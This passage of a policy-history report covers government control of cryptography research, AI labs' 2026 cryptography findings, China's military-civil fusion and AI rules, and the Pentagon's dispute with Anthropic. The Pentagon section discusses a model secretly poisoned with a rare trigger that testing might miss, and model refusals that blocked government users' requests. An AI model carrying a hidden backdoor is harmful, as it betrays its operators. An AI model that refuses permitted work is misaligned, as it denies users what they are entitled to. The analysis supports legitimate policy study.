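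In 1981 the group proposed a voluntary system instead. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return the manuscripts promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or accept the outcome. Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and that voluntary review could be the first step toward compulsory review.

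By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found a security problem in only two. Wallerstein writes that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction, but does not say what the authors changed. The review therefore had little direct effect on what was published, though it is unclear from the figures whether some authors avoided sensitive subjects or did not submit their work.

The NSA still feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, and it disliked that journals received manuscripts at the same time as the agency's own reviewers. Inman had by then become deputy director of the CIA. The MacNeil-Lehrer Report (1982), a television news program, reported that he had twice told scientists that the government might impose restraint if they did not practice it voluntarily.

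### The agency's case and the researchers' case

The NSA had good reason to worry about even theoretical papers. Governments keep encryption equipment for decades. In 1982 some American devices dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the agency was designing others to last through 2030. A new theory could expose weaknesses in old machines long before anyone could replace them. It could also alert foreign governments to weaknesses in their own codes, which they would then fix. And the NSA could hardly tell an author which codes a paper endangered without revealing the secret it wanted to protect.

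The researchers replied that the country needed strong public encryption. Banks and businesses were moving to electronic communications, and Wallerstein acknowledged that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by manipulating poorly protected data. Too much secrecy could therefore harm national security. In a report for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, a contractor similarly urged officials to weigh the civilian benefits of cryptography against its military disadvantages before restricting it.

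Researchers also had reason to doubt the NSA's neutrality. Like the AEC, the agency had two duties that could conflict, because encryption that protected Americans could also keep the NSA from reading foreign messages. Banisar argues in *Stopping Science* that the government has tried since the Second World War to limit public cryptography to preserve its ability to monitor communications anywhere in the world.

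The first 46 papers support the researchers' view that dangerous results were rare, even by the NSA's own standard. The fear of a blockbuster could still be justified, because a single paper could matter more than all the others. The spread of RSA has since confirmed the researchers' claim about civilian needs. Nobody outside the agency knows how much intelligence it lost as a result.

### The 1982 report and the 1985 directive

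A panel of the National Academies took up the wider question of university research and Soviet spying, and heard from Inman, Hellman and Rivest. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all of four conditions:

- It was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
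- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The panel suggested written agreements for the few projects that met all four criteria but did not justify classification. Under these agreements, the sponsoring agency would have 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript but no power to order them. The panel doubted that the cryptographers' voluntary review would work in most other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and one agency that understood all of them.

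President Ronald Reagan settled on a simpler rule in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189. Under the directive, fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, was to stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control over such research at universities and laboratories with federal funding, the government had to classify it rather than create a category in between. The directive made an exception for restrictions in existing statutes, so secrecy orders and export controls survived. Because it dealt with federally funded research, it did not settle what a company could do with discoveries it had paid for itself.

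### The AI findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two American developers of frontier AI, announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, which both companies posted (Anthropic, 2026), they said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

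The public first heard of the findings on December 2, when the NSA and two other federal offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems now in use. The offices said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies say that their findings do not affect the federal standards for post-quantum cryptography.

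OpenAI and Anthropic have not named the vulnerable algorithms, published their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries. Johnson reported on December 6 that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the weaknesses break any system completely or only undermine its mathematical assumptions (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, 2026).

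The companies cited no law, contract or order that required them to report. Executive Order 13526 covers information produced by or for the government, and a secrecy order can be issued only when there is a patent application. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, instead referred to the companies' commitments in the White House Accord, which six AI companies had signed on September 29. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes those commitments as voluntary. Inman's warnings showed, though, that researchers may volunteer because they expect to be compelled if they don't.

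| | Who saw the result before publication | Who decided whether to publish | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davida's device, 1978 | The Patent Office | The government | Yes, with a fine and prison |
| Adleman's grant, 1980 | The NSF, if the result might need classification | Adleman, unless the government classified it | A condition of the grant |
| Voluntary review, from 1981 | The NSA and the journal | The author | None |
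| AI findings, 2026 | The government | The companies, in consultation with the government | None that the companies cited |

Anthropic had handled less dangerous findings more openly. In July it published attacks on two algorithms that did not affect any system in use. On November 16 it gave its results on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards, to outside cryptographers, including members of a new group of 21 that advises on disclosure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer, so the attack posed no practical danger. Anthropic published the results. In their joint statement on the weaknesses in current systems, the companies mentioned no outside review, so the public has to rely on their word and the government's.

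The case for withholding the methods is strong, because attackers could use them before organizations had replaced the weak systems. But the partial disclosure led to rumors that common encryption had collapsed, and cryptocurrencies fell sharply. The headline of Tangermann's *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026) went well beyond what the agency had said. Organizations also cannot tell which systems to replace first, because they do not know which algorithms are weak.

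In 1980 the NSA knew things about codes that it could not share with university researchers, and it wanted to see their work. In 2026 the companies made the discoveries and told the NSA, which gave them much more authority in practice than Adleman or Davida had. They also control the models that found the weaknesses. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Unless they make exceptions, these safeguards will also hinder academics who want to test the same systems.

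Some people want to restrict cryptographic research by American AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI replied, as researchers might have in 1980, that people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive attacks, and that adversaries will make similar discoveries anyway. On publication, however, the two companies now take the position the NSA took in 1980. The review group has asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each.

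## Military-civil fusion in China

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and personnel so that each serves the other. Kania (2023), a specialist on the Chinese military, told a US congressional commission that the aim is what President Xi Jinping calls an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026, they could largely decide what to publish. A Chinese company with similar findings would face broader secrecy laws and might also have the military as a customer.

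### From the bomb program to a national strategy

China developed its first atomic bomb (1964), hydrogen bomb (1967) and satellite (1970) entirely within the state. The government kept even the scientists' names secret. Yu Min, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, began that work in 1961, and the government did not reveal his role until 1988. The state employed almost every physicist, so one who refused an assignment had nowhere else to do physics.

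After 1978 Deng Xiaoping switched much of the defense industry to making civilian goods, and technology and staff moved mainly from the military to the civilian economy. Military-civil fusion puts more emphasis on the reverse, bringing private companies and civilian universities into weapons work. President Hu Jintao introduced the phrase in 2007, according to The Wire China (2024), and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. In January 2017 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, set up a commission to oversee it, with Xi as chairman (IBTimes UK, *Chinese President Xi Jinping to head new commission*). The provinces then created their own commissions.

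Chinese leaders stopped using the phrase "military-civil fusion" in public around 2019, as American officials began to attack the policy. The five-year plan outlines issued in March 2021 and March 2026 do not mention it. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 essay in The Diplomat, argues that the government hid the policy instead of dropping it. The party's charter still named the strategy after its 2022 revision, public sources mentioned the central commission's office as recently as that year, and Shandong province's commission was still at work in 2025.

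McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), are more cautious about the motive. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, they call the reasons for the silence unclear but find that Beijing's goals for the defense sector have stayed the same. The provincial offices make it unlikely that the policy has ended, though they do not show whether the central commission still makes important decisions.

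### Laboratories and universities

In 2016 a national marine laboratory in Qingdao and the navy's submarine academy founded a joint laboratory for maritime military-civil fusion. A rear admiral leads it, and its members have fitted underwater gliders with acoustic sensors for hunting submarines. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* reports that the joint laboratory later took a neutral name. Civilian scientists there can raise safety concerns, but the director who hears them is an officer in the navy, which wants the equipment. Groves also planned at first to put the scientists at Los Alamos under military command, but he gave way because they could leave for other war work.

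State key laboratories are research groups at universities, institutes and companies that receive official status and funding. Officials evaluate them periodically and can withdraw the status. A laboratory that turns down a government priority therefore risks losing future funding, even if nobody ordered it to do the work.

The Seven Sons of National Defense are seven universities with especially close ties to China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees them, and they do applied weapons work as well as basic research. Harbin Engineering University, for example, won a contract to develop a model for reassigning tasks within a swarm of underwater vehicles.

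Other universities can also take on secret research, but they must first set up a secrecy commission under the party committee, led by the party secretary or the university president, and appoint someone responsible for secrecy in every project group. Candidates for secret work must support the party, have no foreign spouse or long-term residency abroad, and show no tendency that could harm national security. The last requirement is vague enough to cover unwelcome advice as well as disloyalty, and would easily cover the AEC's charge that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

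Researchers remain under restrictions after they leave secret work. Rules described in a 2019 university handbook limit their foreign travel and contacts for at least one to three years, depending on the post, and for at least five years if they worked on nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles or nuclear submarines. A scientist who resigns in protest therefore cannot quickly raise the objection in another country or continue a career there. Universities find these rules hard to enforce. In 2017 the secrecy administration's journal published a complaint that university staff were used to sharing information and changed jobs easily.

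### Permits for weapons work

A private company needs official permission before it can work on weapons. *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises*, a 2014 Chinese document available in English from CSET, lists separate reviews of a company's secrecy, quality control, license for weapons research and production, and fitness as a military contractor. It describes the reviews as slow and cumbersome and calls for lower barriers. In 2015 the government cut the list of weapons work that requires a license to 755 items, a third of the 2005 total, according to DefenseMirror's *China Liberalizes Private Entry Into Defence Research* (2015).

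The secrecy qualification is the hardest permit to get. The applicant must have existed in China for at least three years. It may not have foreign shareholders or direct foreign investment, and indirect foreign investment may not exceed 20 percent. Directors and senior managers must be Chinese citizens. The company must create an internal secrecy body, train its staff and accept repeated inspections. Since July 2021 the qualification has had two grades instead of three, with the higher one for top-secret work, according to a permit guide published by the company TIMEWELL.

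A company's owners can refuse secret weapons work by not applying, a choice the scientists in the bomb program lacked. Employees are in a weaker position. A company that has leaked secrets within the past year does not qualify, so an engineer who warns outsiders about a dangerous project endangers the employer's business as well as his or her own job. This gives colleagues a strong reason to keep the engineer quiet.

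The permits also kept most companies out. By early 2019, only about 2,000 civilian companies had licenses to supply the defense sector, out of an estimated 500,000 that could have contributed. Some military buyers and state-owned companies demanded the secrecy qualification even for products that were not secret.

### Procurement and investment

The PLA publishes some of its contracts, so researchers can measure who does the work. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded and published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find and sort the notices, and checked a sample by hand. The contracts went to 1,560 organizations. The researchers looked up the ownership of the 338 that had won two or more, and found that 243 of them, or 72 percent, were companies that reported no state ownership.

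| Winners of at least two contracts | Total value, where published | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The companies without reported state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but state-owned companies received 63 percent of the money. Private companies thus take part widely, but mostly in small contracts, while the established defense groups get the expensive ones. The two kinds of company won similar shares of the contracts they bid for, 61 and 63 percent, but this is weak evidence of open competition because each notice names only the three strongest bidders.

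The notices leave out classified contracts, and some of the companies that look private almost certainly have informal ties to the state. The contracts with published values add up to $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of Chinese military spending. McFaul and colleagues also say it is unclear whether fusion policy caused the private companies to take part. The number of notices from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 percent, not the 16 percent the study gives.

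Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years. They found that the PLA wanted AI for every domain of warfare, including systems that help commanders make decisions. The requests are evidence of what the military wants, but not of what it has received or whether those systems work.

Competition makes it harder for one company to stop a project. Across the notices, 3,789 organizations submitted bids, so if one supplier declines a job as unsafe, the PLA can probably find another. Private suppliers also have to accept strict terms and audits. The large state-owned defense groups can resist the military's demands more easily, but they have less reason to do so for the sake of safety. In early 2019 the PLA still paid them their costs plus 5 percent, so their profit grew with the cost of a project.

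Even a public contract may reveal little about the risks of the research it funds. Northwestern Polytechnical University won a contract worth almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". An outside scientist could not tell from the title what the algorithm would control.

The state also supports fusion through grants, prizes and investment funds. Sichuan province, for example, offered companies 2 percent of what they invested in research on fusion products, up to ten million renminbi. A national fund invests in companies whose products have both military and civilian uses. The Wire China found in 2024 that listed companies had begun to obscure the fund's name. An investor can influence a company's plans and choice of managers without giving orders, and hiding the investor's name makes that influence harder for outsiders to see.

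### State secrets and intelligence laws

Chinese law defines state secrets as matters that bear on national security and interests, that officials have designated by legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time, according to NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the legislature kept this broad definition when it revised the law in February 2024. The law expressly includes secrets in science and technology.

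The revision also added a category of "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could have adverse effects if leaked, according to Atlas News (2024). An agency can therefore require its staff to protect a critical safety report even if it is unclassified. Regulations issued later that year call for strict checks on people in confidential work and punishment for those responsible for leaks, China Daily reported.

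Chinese officials may not classify matters that the law requires them to publish. But the National Administration of State Secrets Protection or its provincial branches settle disputes over whether something is secret. The administration is the public name of a Communist Party office, so these disputes stay within the party's secrecy system. In the United States, by contrast, anyone who requests a record under the Freedom of Information Act can ask a federal court to review whether officials classified it properly.

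China's safety rules for military research are largely unpublished. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised rules on military equipment research* (2025) reports that in early 2025 Xi signed new regulations on military equipment research, which cover safety and confidentiality. Naval Technology noted that the defense ministry gave few details beyond the number of articles and chapters. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the regulations let a scientist stop a dangerous test.

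Two other laws weaken a company's power to refuse. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Minnie Chan reported in the South China Morning Post that a revision of the National Defence Law that took effect in 2021 gave the Central Military Commission, which Xi heads, authority to mobilize civilian resources to defend the national interest.

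### Whether companies have to take part

American officials have described fusion as compulsory. In January 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the military "under penalty of law". Vice President Mike Pence had made a similar claim three months earlier. CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) notes that American officials used the policy to justify a broad range of measures, so they had a reason to stress its reach.

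Chinese documents on procurement mostly describe a government trying to attract reluctant companies. The 2014 document cited barriers as a problem, and later programs offered money. By official Chinese figures, fewer than 3.5 percent of the relevant civilian companies took part in military development and production in 2016. Many avoided sharing know-how with defense companies because the law protected their intellectual property poorly. If the military could routinely take any technology it wanted, these companies could not have withheld theirs so easily.

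Pompeo's claim describes what the state could demand in a crisis better than it describes how the PLA usually gets its technology. The low participation figures are old, and contracts from 2023 and 2024 show many private companies competing for AI work. A company that takes this work for the money can still come to depend on it, much as American university laboratories did in the 1940s.

### Who approves an AI model

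In China, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public may need the state's approval first. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk for companies to test for, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The provider remains legally responsible for what its service produces even after registration.

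The regulator can therefore keep a model from the Chinese public, a stronger formal power than American testers have under voluntary agreements. But the tests concentrate on what a chatbot says, and the 2023 rules exempt research and internal use that do not serve the public. A company could train a model with dangerous abilities and use it internally without the registration. Military use falls under separate rules. In military AI, the official phrase "safe, reliable, controllable" leaves final authority with the state, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

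China's rules on research ethics, which took effect in December 2023, require many institutions to set up review committees that can reject a project or halt one already under way. Outside experts must also review some riskier projects, including highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting safety or health. However, each institution appoints its own committee, so members may hesitate to block a project the institution's leaders want.

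In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments through an industry alliance to test their models for dangerous behavior and maintain safety teams. The commitments are voluntary and give no outside body the right to stop a release. In September 2025 a national standards committee published a second version of its AI safety framework, which warns that humans could lose control of AI and that AI could aid work on biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow.

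The Cairo Review calls the government's approach "state steering". Officials can influence AI companies through registration, data rules, procurement and access to computing power, so they have little need to take the companies over. A takeover might drive away the engineers that progress depends on. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, those engineers have real authority because they know how the models work, and they may put in less effort if the state overrules them too often.

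Researchers' influence also depends on being able to leave. According to American press reports in early 2025, Chinese authorities told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, and DeepSeek held some employees' passports. Unlike the rules for people in secret work, these limits do not come from a published regulation, and it is unclear how many people they affect. If the reports are accurate, these researchers have less chance to take a job abroad or discuss dangers with foreign colleagues in person.

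### The export controls proposed in October 2026

On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times. A company needs a license to export a restricted technology.

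| Technology or service | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data | Banned |
| AI agents for national defense, critical information infrastructure or core government work | Banned |
| Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities | Could be restricted |
| Foreign customers' access to a model through a programming interface | Not covered |

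Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count roughly measures its size. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan Ho-Him, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the threshold. The commerce ministry said the measures would prevent misuse and keep AI "under human control". *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that the ministry also described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

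The proposal would give officials a new power to stop a Chinese company from deploying a powerful model on computers abroad. They could use it for safety, but the size threshold is a poor measure of danger because smaller models can have dangerous capabilities too. The exception for programming interfaces suggests that keeping the technology in China is the stronger concern, since a foreign user could still get dangerous help from a model running on a Chinese server.

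Open models are harder to control, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offer simplified licensing for other open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Officials might therefore get a say on a large new model just before its release. Companies already have to register some transfers in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Joint safety research with foreign laboratories could also need a license if it involved sharing restricted technology.

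### When scientists changed policy

Chinese scientists have some influence over dangerous technology. In March 1986 four senior scientists from the weapons and space programs wrote to Deng Xiaoping that China was falling behind in advanced technology. He endorsed their proposal within two days, and it became the 863 Program, which funded both civilian and military research. The same year the bomb designers Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min urged the leadership to speed up nuclear testing before other countries could agree on a ban. The leadership accepted their advice, and China finished its tests in July 1996, shortly before it signed the test ban treaty.

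Both cases show that trusted scientists could get top leaders to listen. But they were asking for more research and more tests, which the leaders had their own reasons to want. Sakharov also had good access to Soviet leaders, but he failed to persuade them to hold back.

Gene editing is a better example of advice in favor of caution. In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day. The authorities stopped his work, a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 a new law made implanting edited human embryos a crime. An international outcry also contributed, and the scientists were criticizing an individual researcher, not a program the state had ordered.

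In April 2003, Jiang Yanyong, a surgeon who had retired from a military hospital in Beijing, told journalists that officials were hiding cases of SARS, a deadly new respiratory disease. *Time* published his account. On April 20 the government raised its count for Beijing from 37 cases to 339 and removed the health minister and the city's mayor. Jiang had no formal right to warn the public, but his warning changed policy within weeks because it reached the foreign press. In 2004 the authorities detained him for about seven weeks after he asked the leadership to reconsider its verdict on the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

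China's leaders also hear from AI scientists. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo at a study session on AI, where Xi spoke of unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. It is unclear from the official summary whether Zheng recommended any limit on development, or how the leaders would have responded if he had.

Almost nothing is publicly known about safety disputes inside Chinese AI companies or military laboratories. Historians know about the American disputes over radiation and reactor cooling from hearings, lawsuits, newspaper leaks and declassified files, much of which came out decades later. China has few comparable sources for its secret research. The published record would look much the same whether researchers there are stopping dangerous projects in private or have objected and lost.

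## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2025–2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a clause in the company's terms that ruled out two military uses of its AI. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, would not let a supplier forbid anything the law allowed. The dispute reached two federal courts in 2026, and the government had to file more than 1,500 pages of its own records, whereas disputes over military AI in China leave few public traces.

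### The $200 million agreement and the "all lawful uses" clause

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, since 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into its operations. That summer it also made agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with the same maximum value. Much of what is known about the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the uncontested facts.

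Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. The department could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. It could not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision, or for mass surveillance of Americans.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand. Under such a clause, the law sets the only limits,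 and the department's own lawyers normally make the first judgment about what the law allows.

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. Anthropic could therefore ask why the department needed a permission it did not plan to use, and the department could object that it owed a company no promise about how it fights.

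### A safety judgment and a limit on use

Anthropic defended its two restrictions on different grounds. Its main argument against autonomous weapons was that the system was unsafe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, that Claude could not yet do this work reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. In January he wrote that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not second-guessing the department's military expertise. A developer that trains and tests a model is well placed to judge whether it is safe for such work. That judgment could also change, because a later model might be reliable enough.

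Anthropic's case against mass surveillance was mostly about rights. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", and it opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but the rights objection would apply even to a perfectly reliable model.

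Strauss argued in 1949 that the AEC could judge whether a hydrogen bomb would work but not its military value. By the same reasoning, Anthropic had a better claim to be heard on autonomous weapons than on surveillance, because it knows no more than Congress about how much surveillance a democracy should permit. But a company doesn't need expertise to decline a sale. Du Pont chose to leave the bomb business after the war, and nobody asked it to justify that choice on safety grounds.

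### How the talks failed

Starting in December 2025, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. By January the press was reporting on the disagreement, and Amodei published a long essay in which he called for firm limits on AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to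 national security, while the second implied the company was essential to it.

On February 26, Amodei publicly refused. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access it wanted. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

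The formal justification came afterward, in a four-page memorandum on the risk that Michael wrote on March 2, the next business day. Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. The department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Yet on March 4, two days after calling Anthropic a hostile party, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. He wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

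### What a supplier can do after delivery

Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", but Anthropic could not do this to the models on the Pentagon's systems. Once Anthropic hands a model over to the department or one of its main contractors, the company has no access to it. Anthropic cannot see what users ask, alter the model or shut it down, and the model does not change by itself. To change anything, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies would test before the department approved it. The government offered no evidence against this account.

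The government said its true concern was what Anthropic might do before delivering a model. A supplier has a lot of influence then, because training largely determines which requests a model will refuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The Pentagon feared something worse, a new version that Anthropic had secretly "poisoned".

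Testing reduces this risk but cannot remove it. Ruling out a rare failure takes a very large number of trials, as it does with nuclear weapons. If a model misbehaves only in response to an unusual trigger, testers might never see it.

The government's revised concern is therefore technically sound, but it applies to every company that sells AI. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It singled out Anthropic because it no longer trusted the company. Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic had tried or planned to interfere with military operations.

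| Safeguard | Kind | What it does once the Pentagon has the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance | Contractual | Forbids the use, but Anthropic can neither see a violation nor block it |
| Training before delivery | Technical | Stays in the model and may make it refuse some requests |
| Monitoring in the government version of Claude | Technical | Scores the risk of each prompt, but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores |
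| Tests before deployment | Technical | Let the Pentagon reject a new model |
| The Pentagon's assurance that it plans neither use | Stated only | Gives Anthropic nothing to enforce |

Anthropic's two restrictions thus depended on the Pentagon keeping its word, which Anthropic had no direct way to check. The company's position was somewhat like that of the University of California in 1943, which ran Los Alamos without its business officer knowing what the laboratory would make. But Anthropic knew much more about its product than the university knew about the laboratory's, and it had tried to set limits in advance.

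### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so his verdict is weak evidence. Going by the table, a technical safeguard can do more than a contractual ban if it can block requests or if the supplier can see what it records. The monitoring in the government version of Claude could not block requests, and Anthropic could not see what it recorded.

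Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, including those with Google, xAI and OpenAI. He said the other companies supplying the department had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In the California case, 38 people who work on AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks.

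### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9.

| | Defense procurement law of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
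|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Interim ruling | Lin blocked the designation on March 26 | The court refused to block it on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by two votes to one, September 25 |

Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk grew when the company began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by blacklisting it without first giving it a chance to respond. Anthropic could have used that chance to correct the claim that it controlled delivered models.

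The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this to mean covert acts, not an open refusal to accept contract terms. She also found procedural faults. The law requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures, and she found no sign that he had. The department's rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

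Lin blocked the designation, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost on one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not argued the claim fully enough. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

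### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. When the judges refused to suspend the designation in April, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the passage.

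In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the reasoning. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the department had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation overseas. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

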